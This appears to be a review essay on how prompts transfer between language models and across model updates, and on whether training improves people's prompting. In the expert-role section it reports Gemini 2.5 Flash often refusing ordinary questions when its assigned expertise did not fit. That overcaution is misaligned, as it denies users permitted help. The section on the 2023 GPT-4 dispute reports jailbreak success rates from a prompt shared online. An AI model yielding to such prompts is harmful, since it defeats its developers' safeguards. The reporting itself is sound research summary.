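In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used six optimisers, including GEPA, to tune prompts for eight models. The models had to solve chess puzzles from a text description of the board, and every search began with a one-sentence prompt asking for the best move. The researchers used 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. After a legal but wrong move, the optimisers that could use written feedback received a reminder to look again at checks, captures, threats and replies.

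Only four of the eight models improved significantly on the puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%. No optimiser improved GPT-5.6 Luna's average score.

The same technique could also have opposite effects on two models. One optimiser, which only adds worked examples from puzzles the model has already solved, raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points and lowered Luna's by 8.5.

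The researchers then ran one tuned prompt from each of seven models on the seven other models, which made 49 pairs of prompt and model. Compared with the one-sentence starting prompt, accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite had gained the most from its own tuned prompt, but that prompt lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models.

The prompt for a model called Jev 1.13 improved the scores of all seven models, by between 0.18 points (one puzzle) and 3.10 points. The largest gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which reached 17.59%, compared with the 16.28% it averaged with its own best optimiser. The other six prompts produced 24 gains and 16 losses.

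Unlike the other models, Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing an answer. A prompt can't raise Jev's score by fixing badly formatted answers, so the search for its prompt could reward only text that led to better moves. That may be why the prompt worked so widely, though one prompt is not enough to tell.

For each source model, the researchers picked the prompt that scored highest in a single run on the test puzzles, then used the same puzzles to measure transfer. A prompt could score highest partly because it happened to suit those puzzles, which would exaggerate its gain on the source model. Some of that luck could carry over to other models too. The researchers repeated each test three times, which reduces the noise between runs, but they would need fresh puzzles to remove this bias.

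In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit on a different task. Eleven models judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used GEPA to tune a prompt for each model, then tried each prompt on the other ten. On average, the borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the recipient's ordinary, untuned prompt, and about 90% of the individual answers stayed the same.

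The chess results and this average don't measure a transfer gap, because they compare the transferred prompt with a plain prompt rather than with one tuned for the new model.

### Tuning on a cheap model for a stronger one

Oved and colleagues did compare moved prompts with prompts tuned on the target model, and their results look much better for transfer. They ran GEPA with a cheap model answering the questions and a strong model rewriting the prompt, and used the resulting prompt unchanged on more expensive models. The four tasks were answering questions that draw on several documents, following detailed instructions, solving competition mathematics problems, and finding documents to verify a claim.

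In 36 of 48 comparisons, the moved prompt did at least as well as the prompt GEPA found on the target model itself. It scored 2.8% higher on average and was never more than about 6% behind. The cheap searches cost 5.6 to 54 times less.

Many of these gaps are positive by the PromptBridge formula, which means that the searches on the target model missed better prompts. One likely reason is that the target model rewrote its own prompts in those searches, while a strong model did the rewriting in the cheaper ones.

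The researchers separated these two factors in one test of instruction following, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target:

| Model answering during the search | Model rewriting the prompt | Haiku 4.5's final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Sonnet 5 | 54.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | 56.0% |

The prompt that Sonnet 5 wrote and tuned on nano, when moved to Haiku, beat the one Haiku wrote for itself by 7.5 points. When Sonnet 5 wrote both prompts, the moved one scored 1.4 points lower than the one tuned on Haiku, a difference small enough to be noise. So on this task, nearly all of the moved prompt's advantage came from its writer, and with a strong writer it made little difference which of the two models answered the questions during the search.

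Oved and colleagues suggest that weak models lead the writer to produce clearer prompts. A strong model can fill in what a vague instruction leaves out, so a search on it may end with a vague prompt, while a weak model fails until the prompt spells everything out. Prompts from searches on weak models were typically 29% longer than those from searches on strong models and contained more explicit commands and prohibitions. However, the two kinds of search also used different writers, so the comparison can't show whether the answering model or the writer made the prompts more explicit.

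If this explanation is right, prompts should also move more easily from weak models to strong ones than the other way. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern. Wang and colleagues also report relative losses of up to 50–70% on xCodeEval when tuned prompts were moved between models of different sizes in the same family, for example from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion-parameter one.

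Searching for better prompts on a cheap model doesn't work if that model almost never succeeds at the task, because the optimiser can't tell better prompts from worse ones. And if the target model is already near its ceiling, no prompt helps much. On the mathematics problems, three OpenAI models using the untuned starting prompt scored within 1–4 points of every tuned result.

### Which parts of a prompt carry over

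Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, looked for the parts of a prompt that a model needs. Their program deleted pieces of a prompt and kept each deletion only if the model still produced the same output. The prompt showed, by example, how to turn a request for a Python function into a list of numbered requirements and a logical formula. On average, the program removed 65% of the text. It mostly deleted explanations of how one request related to the next, and more often kept the numbering and the requirements.

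The researchers then ran each shortened prompt on the other five of their six open models. At a temperature of zero, 22 of the 30 pairs produced usable output, which matched the full prompt's output by 78% on average, or about 57% if unusable pairs count as zero. At a temperature of 0.5, 28 pairs produced usable output, and the average match was 75%, or about 70% with unusable pairs counted as zero.

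Very short prompts transferred worst. The shortest, at about 29 tokens, averaged 49% on the models that could use it at a temperature of zero. Qwen-2.5-32B's prompt of about 63 tokens worked on no other model, while a longer version of about 97 tokens, made at the higher temperature, worked on all five and averaged 93%. The program seems to have deleted text that only the other models needed. These results come from a single example prompt, and they measure whether a model reproduces an earlier output, which may not be the best answer.

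Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, studied a commercial use. Their prompts extract product details, such as the screen size of a laptop, from the listings of a large online shop. The researchers, who work at Amazon, divided each prompt into three parts:

- The meaning: definitions of the details to extract and rules for labelling them.
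- The structure: the required output format and what to write when a detail is missing.
- The interface: conventions of a particular provider, such as how to mark the standing instructions.

The experiment reused the text that carried the prompt's meaning word for word on each new model, while a program searched for new versions of the structure and interface. The program rejected any prompt that produced invalid output and penalised prompts whose results varied from run to run. Most searches settled within 8 to 13 attempts.

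Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that statements of meaning transfer reliably between models, while format rules need adapting to each one. Their translated prompts succeeded with the meaning unchanged, which supports the first claim. But the program had to keep the meaning fixed, so the study didn't test whether rewording it would have helped further.

By contrast, much of the text that remained in the shortened prompts and still worked on other models showed what format to use. The two findings are compatible because the shortened prompts gave an example of the format in ordinary text, while many of the commercial rules dealt with conventions that differ between providers.

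### Why the results differ, and what they say about skill

The results differ partly because the studies used different tasks. If prompts barely affect the answers to a task, any prompt will seem to transfer well. In the Meta study, models chose among three labels, and most answers stayed the same whichever tuned prompt the models received. On SWE-bench, a model can go wrong at any of many steps, so instructions about how to proceed can matter a great deal.

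The result also depends on the starting prompt. A borrowed prompt can beat a one-sentence chess prompt much more easily than it can beat a prompt that someone has already developed for the new model. General guidance that the search added is also more likely to help a second model than worked examples that happened to suit the first, or wording that fixed the first model's formatting mistakes.

A company that relies on only one of these studies could therefore be misled about whether to keep its old prompts. In many cases, keeping a plain, explicit prompt when moving to a stronger model probably won't make results much worse, but it may miss a large improvement, as it did for o3 on SWE-bench.

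These experiments all test prompt text, so they give little direct evidence about whether a person's skill carries over from one model to another. The closest evidence comes from changing which model wrote the prompts. When nano had answered the questions during the search, replacing Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 5 as the rewriter raised the score on Haiku by 15 points. Sonnet 5 had no access to Haiku's responses to its prompts, so some of its advantage as a writer did not depend on information about the target model.

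Prompts rewritten by a weak model can perform worse than the originals. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5 to summarise the differences between models and rewrite the prompts, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 36.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 45.0% with the original prompt. Jahani and colleagues also found that automatically rewriting people's prompts made their results worse.

Only Venkataraman and colleagues compared automatic prompt translation with translation by human experts. With text alone, Amazon's Nova Lite model scored 75.1% on their measure of accuracy with a standard prompt, 76.6% with an expert's translation and 76.5% with the automatic one. When the model also received product images, it scored 77.4% with the expert's translation and 77.3% with the automatic one. The automatic method did about as well as the experts and cut manual iteration by 97%.

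On this task, adapting a prompt to a new model improved results by about 1.5 points, and software could do most of that work in place of an expert. But the software reused definitions and labelling rules that people had already written, and the study did not ask novices to write or adapt anything. Adapting a finished prompt is also a narrower skill than working out what the prompt should ask for.

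## What happens to prompts and techniques when a model is updated

The effect of updates on prompts first drew wide attention in 2023, when many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 suspected that it was getting worse.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 identical prompts. In one test, they asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The March snapshot usually wrote out its reasoning, while the June one tended to reply with a single word. The average reply shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four.

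All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March snapshot almost always called a number prime, and the June snapshot almost always called it composite. They concluded that the model's default guess had changed, and that neither snapshot could tell primes from composites. Even when the March snapshot listed the divisors it needed to check, it usually did not check them.

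Chen and colleagues later revised their paper and added 500 composite numbers of their own. On this balanced set, accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that gives the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, but the March result does not. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, which removed the easy cases, such as even numbers.

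The revised paper also gives results without the instruction to think step by step. Adding the instruction raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March but by almost nothing in June. Without the instruction, accuracy would have fallen by only 8 or 9 points between the snapshots, instead of 33. Most of the decline therefore occurred because a well-known prompting technique had stopped working.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it may show only with the right prompt, from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. Developers regularly fine-tune their models, which can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capabilities mostly intact. Running one prompt on two snapshots measures only behaviour. To show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, someone would have had to try new prompts on the June snapshot and find none that worked. In a talk that October, the two said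 that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

The second disputed test used 50 easy programming problems. The share of GPT-4's unedited replies that a programming website accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody checked whether the code between the marks was correct. This objection matters for a claim about ability, but less to a developer whose software runs the reply directly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write that it is little comfort to users that the capability still exists.

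In a third test, Chen and colleagues used a prompt shared online for getting around a model's safety training. With this prompt, GPT-4 directly answered 78% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 100% to 96% over the same period.

### Old prompts in a deployed application

The 2023 tests used prompts that the researchers wrote for those tests. *Prompt Migration*, by Tripathi, Nema and colleagues at Tursio (2025), describes what happened to prompts that a business depended on. Tursio built its search product, which turns plain-English questions into database queries, on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI later gave a year's notice that it would shut that model down, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then withdrew with three months' notice. The product now runs on GPT-4.1.

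With the old prompts, the product passed 100% of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Even small drops like these could affect many user questions, because each question triggers 33 model calls on average. If every call had an independent 2% chance of failing, about half of all questions would hit at least one failure. Tripathi and colleagues don't specify whether a test covers a single call or a whole question, so the true effect could be much smaller.

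Many of the failures involved things that GPT-4 had inferred without being told. For example, when a user asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 tended to leave out the command that sorts results by date. OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model would follow instructions more closely and infer unstated rules less. Tursio's old prompt for extracting search filters had three short instructions and some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format and tells the model to infer columns that the question only implies. Such prompts grew from a few lines to about a page, and GPT-4.1 passed every test with them.

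The company now follows a fixed procedure for each new model:

1. Run a set of 110 questions, taken from real customer use and graded by difficulty, on the new model.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind any failures.
3. Use the developer's prompting guide to work out what needs to change.
4. Run the questions again, and repeat the previous two steps until all of them pass.
5. Run the older tests for current customers. If any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

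Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

Tursio had tuned each set of prompts until it passed, so the two perfect scores don't show how well the prompts would handle unfamiliar questions. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report how the new, explicit prompts perform on GPT-4-32k. If they would have worked there too, Tursio might have avoided some of the trouble by writing explicit prompts from the start.

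### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model update is more likely to break requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they rotated the selection so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and missing from others. A program or a judge model then checked the answers against all 20. The judge agreed with human reviewers 95.6% of the time on average.

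The researchers ran these prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. After an update, compliance with a given requirement usually stayed about the same or improved, but it fell in 22.9% of cases. When a prompt did not state a requirement, compliance with it fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Even a small update could cause such a drop. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim.

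These figures probably understate the risk to behaviour that a developer already relies on, because they include requirements that models rarely met before the update. If compliance starts at 10%, it can't fall by 20 points. Unstated requirements more often start that low, because models met them 22.6 points less often on average than stated ones.

Models meet many requirements that the prompt doesn't state. In 41.1% of cases, they satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They met format rules most reliably and were worst at rules that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. A developer who sees the right behaviour has no reason to add the requirement to the prompt, and may not notice when a later version of the model stops meeting it.

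Stating every requirement in the prompt is only a partial solution, because compliance can drop as the list grows. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements at once, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0%. Newer models can handle longer lists, as the tests on single models showed, but they also fail when given enough demanding requirements. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers keep a full list of requirements, test all of them on every new version, and include in the prompt only those that version doesn't meet without being told. When they had a program choose which requirements to state, average compliance rose by 3.8% and the prompts became more than 40% shorter.

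### Step-by-step reasoning and expert roles

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step, is one of the most widely used techniques. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested it on eight models in the second Wharton report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), using the same 198 science questions as in the first. Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt.

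For the five models not built to reason before answering, asking for steps gave better average accuracy than asking for an immediate answer. The gain was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4 for GPT-4o mini, which could have been chance. Requests that asked for steps took 35% to 600% longer.

The answers also became more variable for three of the five models. The share of questions that a model got right all 25 times fell for those three, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but stayed about the same for GPT-4o and rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This share can fall even while the average improves. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 25 times out of 25 and another five times out of 25. With step-by-step reasoning, it gets the first right 23 times and the second 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 76%, but it no longer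 gets either question right every time.

The other three models already reasoned before answering. Asking them to think step by step raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made requests take 20–80% longer. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly on every attempt fell by 13.1 points. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had gained more from the technique than any other model tested.

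Meincke and colleagues measured the gains for the older models against a prompt that demanded an immediate answer. That demand stops a model from reasoning when it otherwise might, so part of the measured gain comes from lower scores in the comparison group. When the researchers left out both instructions, many models worked through the problem anyway.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth Wharton report, tested the habit of telling a model that it is an expert. It covered six models, including both Gemini Flash versions, and used the science questions and 300 harder multiple-choice questions on engineering, law and chemistry. On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the second set, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineer role raising its accuracy by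 8.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not improve, and it often refused to answer when its assigned expertise did not fit the question, on average in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on the science questions when told it was a young child. Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model. With so many combinations of role, model and question set, a few differences would also look significant by chance.

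The study included no model older than GPT-4o, so it does not show that expert roles used to work and then stopped. Every prompt, including the baseline, began by telling the model that it was a very intelligent assistant, so the researchers measured what an expert role adds to a milder one. They also scored only factual accuracy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have recommended assigning roles, and a role may still be useful for setting tone or point of view.

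### Why a helpful instruction stops helping

When a prompting trick works, a developer has good reason to train the next model to do the same thing without being asked. This training improves the model's performance without the instruction, so adding the instruction helps less. Meincke and colleagues found, for example, that asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to models that already reasoned by default.

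An instruction written to correct a model's weakness can become harmful when a new model no longer has that weakness. Suppose an assistant searches the web for only half of the questions that need it. Its developer adds a line in capitals saying it must search, and the share rises to 90%. If the next version already searches for 90% of those questions without that line, keeping it may make the assistant search for many others that don't need it. Anthropic describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and advises developers to replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" with plain wording. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so old instructions to verify answers can make it check too much, which wastes time and tokens.

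Sometimes an instruction conflicts with a new safeguard. Many older prompts tell the model to write out its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, such instructions can now trigger a refusal, because the company screens for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

A new version may also not follow an instruction that used to work. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeys a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that this line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above. Developers have to lower the effort setting instead. An application that relied on the line to keep replies within a small token limit can now use the whole limit on thinking and return no text.

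The idea that training absorbs useful tricks fits all but the last two of these cases, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Wharton tests compared finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of training on any one trick. The AI companies know how they trained their models, but they give most of their prompting advice without figures.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an exception. Anthropic removed more than 80% of the tool's standing instructions for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. The old instructions included a rule to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. This prevented bad comments from earlier models but was sometimes wrong, since complicated code may need a longer explanation. The new instruction is to match the style of the surrounding code.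 The result suggests that most of the deleted text had become unnecessary for the tasks Anthropic tested, though removing it may have affected behaviour that those evaluations don't measure.

### What developers advise at each release

OpenAI's advice on updating prompts changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends changing as little as possible, by replacing the model's name first and then editing only the prompts that depend directly on it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI told developers to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that old prompts often spell out a process because earlier models needed more help, and that this can make the new model's answers mechanical.

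A developer who keeps the old prompt and changes only the model can see what the new version does differently. Starting afresh may uncover a better prompt. Developers can also do both, by running the old prompt first to get a baseline and then trying a minimal one.

However, a minimal prompt leaves more to the model's defaults, and Yang and colleagues found that updates are more likely to break requirements the prompt leaves unstated. Separating the result a developer wants from the steps for getting there partly resolves this conflict. OpenAI's warning is mainly about prescribing steps, and the company sometimes asks for more detail about the result than before. For example, it notes that customer-facing applications may need to specify the personality, warmth and formatting they want from GPT-5.5.

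Some advice has changed little from one release to the next:

- State the goal clearly, including what a good result looks like.
- Give the relevant background and the reason for the request.
- Show examples of the output you want.
- Test the prompt on your own tasks before and after changing models.

Other advice has reversed, at least for particular models. The GPT-5.5 row in this table comes from OpenAI's guidance, and the rest from Anthropic's.

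| Earlier practice | Newer advice | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Use the built-in reasoning, and ask in the prompt only when it is off | Current Claude models |
| Tell the model to check its work | Remove the instruction | Claude Opus 5 |
| Use emphatic commands to make the model use tools | Use ordinary wording | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Set strict rules to prevent bad outcomes | Let the model use judgement in most cases | Claude Code with Claude 5 models |
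| Give examples of how to use a tool | Design the tool so that its options make its use clear | Claude Code with Claude 5 models |
| Describe each step of the process | Describe the result | GPT-5.5 |

Several of these reversals apply only to certain tasks or models. Anthropic still recommends examples for controlling the format and tone of an answer, and has dropped them only for tool use. It also still recommends asking most Claude models to check their work, so a developer who runs two of its models may need to give them opposite instructions. Advice can also return. The Decoder notes that role definitions, which some had dismissed as outdated, returned to the top of OpenAI's suggested prompt structure with GPT-5.5.

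OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to whatever it reads, including instruction files that a team may have written for an older model and forgotten. Unclear or conflicting guidance in these files can make the model stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit the files and state which instructions take priority.

### Keeping versions and records

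Developers who use Apple's on-device model may have to support several versions at once, because the model changes with operating system updates, which customers install at different times. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* says that a prompt should ideally stay fairly stable across versions. When it can't, Apple advises keeping a separate numbered prompt for each model version, with a log of changes, and having the app load the one that matches the customer's system. Developers can change a prompt written into the app's code only by releasing a new version of the app, but if the app fetches its prompts from a server, they can correct a mistake or return to an earlier prompt much sooner.

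Apple also tells developers to record what their prompts produce before an update, because it offers the older model for comparison only through its beta programme. A developer who compares the old and new outputs may notice that the model has stopped doing something useful, even if nobody had written it down as a requirement or tested for it.

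## Do skilled people get more out of the same model

When a new model replaces an old one, people change how they write to it, often without reading any guidance. Jahani and colleagues measured how much those changes help in two experiments with 3,750 participants in total. They published their plans for both experiments before collecting data.

### Copying a picture with an old and a new model

In the first experiment, 1,893 people recruited online tried to recreate a target picture with an image generator. The researchers randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 automatically rewriting every prompt before the image model received it. Participants didn't know which model they had or that software might change their words. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, with the target and all their earlier attempts on the screen. Those whose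 best image ranked in the top fifth earned three times the basic fee.

The researchers generated ten images from each prompt, used a neural network to score each image's similarity to the target, and averaged the scores. Identical images score 1. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

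To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the prompts written for each model on the other model. They also regenerated the original images at the same time, in case either model had changed since the experiment.

The old prompts scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, so the change of model accounts for about 51% of the total gain. On DALL-E 3, the prompts written for it scored another 0.0079 higher than the old ones. This gain from adapting the prompts is 48% of the total in the published paper and 49% in an earlier draft. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 were not reliably better than the old ones, so the added detail helped only with a model that could use it.

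The even split is a rough estimate. The p-value for the prompting part is 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so adapted prompting could account for anywhere from about 6% to 90% of the gain.

Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite people's prompts removed 58% of the benefit of using DALL-E 3. People whose prompts were rewritten scored only 0.0069 higher than DALL-E 2 users, slightly less than the gain from running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. GPT-4 could not see the target image and often added details unrelated to it. Optimisation software, by contrast, scores each revision against known answers.

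### Designing a logo

In the second experiment, in mid-2025, 1,857 people designed a logo using the same three set-ups. One brief asked for a brewery logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to match, so GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compared logos in pairs and picked the better of each pair. The researchers turned nearly 21 million comparisons into a strength score for each logo.

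DALL-E 3 users scored 0.81 higher than DALL-E 2 users. On the usual scale for such scores, a logo with that advantage would win about 69% of its comparisons. Nearly 93% of the gain came from the model, and about 7% came from adapted prompts. The prompts' share would raise a logo's win rate only from 50% to 51%, and it could be due to chance. Automatically rewriting prompts made no reliable difference either.

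Participants again wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but this time it hardly helped. Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. They argue that precise prompting matters when there is a fixed target, and much less when many results are acceptable. The scoring may also have played a part, because a careful prompt can hardly earn a better score when people don't agree on what makes a logo better. Raters who judged about 19,000 pairs of logos often disagreed so much that the researchers could not use their verdicts as a benchmark.

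### Whether a better model narrows the gap between people

The formula that Jahani and colleagues use for quality, Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), makes a prediction about skill. Suppose each unit of effort costs the user k, and people keep refining a prompt until more effort no longer pays. The quality they reach is then

Q\* = 1 − k/(θs),

where θ is again the model's capacity and s the user's skill. Take k = 0.05 and two users with skills of 0.25 and 0.5. With a model of capacity 0.4, they reach 0.50 and 0.75. With one of capacity 0.8, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, so the gap between them falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The skilled user still does better, but has less room left to improve.

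The results partly fit the theory. In the picture task, DALL-E 3 raised scores by about 0.021 at the 10th percentile and about 0.012 at the 90th, which narrowed the gap between low and high scorers. The gap also narrowed in the logo task. Most of the narrowing came from the model. The theory also predicts that skilled users gain more than others from adapting their prompts, but the picture task showed no reliable sign of this.

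These percentiles rank results rather than people, and a result can be poor because of bad luck or a careless first attempt. The earlier draft by Jahani and colleagues treated the ranks as levels of skill, but the published version describes them only as points in the distribution of outcomes. The experiments therefore show that people in general adapt to a better model within a single session, but not how much more a skilled person gets from it than an unskilled one.

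### How novices go wrong

The best-known early study of how novices fail at prompting is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. According to Fan and Liu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks*, its main finding was that people without AI expertise often relied on trial and error instead of systematically working out why an exchange had failed.

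Beginners may also leave out information that the model needs. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, studied students who were asking language models to write code and found that the information in a prompt predicted success. When the researchers changed the technical vocabulary in the prompts, they concluded that poor vocabulary accompanies failure but doesn't cause it. Students also got stuck making trivial edits, which is understandable if they thought the problem was the wording.

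People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have this problem. Of the 234 students Fan and Liu surveyed, 72% said they could refine a prompt after seeing the first answer, but the survey did not test whether they could. Training experiments do test people, and they have found that confidence and performance can change independently.

### What training changes

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, compared two ways of teaching 30 novices to write prompts. Before and after the training, each participant saw examples of a working program, such as a noughts-and-crosses game or a travel adviser, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. For the training, half spent 40 minutes practising how to state requirements, with a tutoring program that pointed out what they had missed or got wrong. The other half watched a standard prompting tutorial, with advice such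 as giving the model a role and including examples, and then practised with ChatGPT.

The group that practised stating requirements raised its score from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the tutorial group gained less than one point. Half of this score measures how completely the prompt states the requirements, which the first group had practised. The other half measures the program that the model produced. The first group gained 12.7 points on that half, so the training also improved the results. People in that group left out fewer requirements after training (3.2 per person, down from 5.6), but they got slightly more wrong.

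Participants could also revise one of their final prompts after seeing what it produced. In the tutorial group, five of the 15 changed nothing, and eight changed only things like wording or grammar. In the other group, eight of the 15 changed the requirements.

The researchers then ran everyone's prompts through a popular prompt-improving tool. The tutorial group's gain rose to 7.3 points, still well below the 19 points the other group had gained without the tool. The tool could supply a common requirement, such as a message for a tied game. But it never added an unusual one, such as crossing out the winning squares, unless the user had asked for it, since no tool can reliably guess a preference the user hasn't mentioned.

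A larger trial found a smaller and less certain effect. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) gave 28 engineering students a 45-minute lesson on writing prompts for code, while 27 others had an equally long lesson on reading code. In the tests, students saw only inputs and outputs, such as a list of numbers before and after filtering. They had to work out the rule and describe it to a model, and a program then checked the code the model wrote. The prompting group improved by 10.8 percentage points and the other group by 1.1. The difference is about three-quarters of a problem out of eight and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Only the prompting group had practised on problems in the test's format, which may explain part of its advantage.

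Confidence in prompting rose by 35 points in the prompting group, but it also rose by 22 points in the group that learned nothing about prompting and barely improved.

It may matter little which general advice people are taught. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared three sets of guidelines. After training, participants wrote more successful prompts and had better conversations with the model, but the improvement did not differ reliably between the sets. The before-and-after comparison can't rule out that participants improved simply through practice.

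The most recent experiment tested whether people keep a good habit once the software stops prompting them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. For the first brief, about half used an interface with questions about the reader, the brief's purpose and how to break the work into parts. Everyone wrote the second brief in an ordinary chat window.

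A language model scored the prompts for the second brief on how clearly they set out the goal and divided up the task. The people who had been guided earlier averaged 14.43 points out of 39, compared with 11.07 for the others. These averages are low partly because 40% of participants pasted in the wording of the task, which the researchers scored as zero. Fewer of the guided people did this (37%, compared with 44%). Among those who wrote their own prompts, the averages work out at about 22.8 for the guided people and 19.7 for the others. Somewhat under half of the overall difference therefore arose because more of the guided people wrote their own prompts.

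The guided group's second briefs also scored higher, by 0.07 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, again as scored by a language model. Human raters read a sample of 107 briefs across the two tasks and found a larger advantage for the second brief, about 0.43 points. The raters saw the headings and layout, which the researchers had removed for the model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

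While using the guidance, participants rated the AI as less helpful, felt less in control of it and reported more mental effort. They spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, but both groups took about 11 minutes on the second.

These trials suggest that under an hour of the right practice can improve what novices get from a fixed model, usually by a modest amount. But the trials by Ma and colleagues, Tran and colleagues, and Kewenig and colleagues measured prompting only within a single session, so they can't show whether the improvement lasts. Kewenig and colleagues contacted participants again about three days later, but only to ask what their briefs had been about, which the guided group remembered more often. All three also compare people whose training differed by less than an hour, and the gap between a novice and someone with years of practice could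 be much larger.

### Success in records of ordinary use

In *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed.

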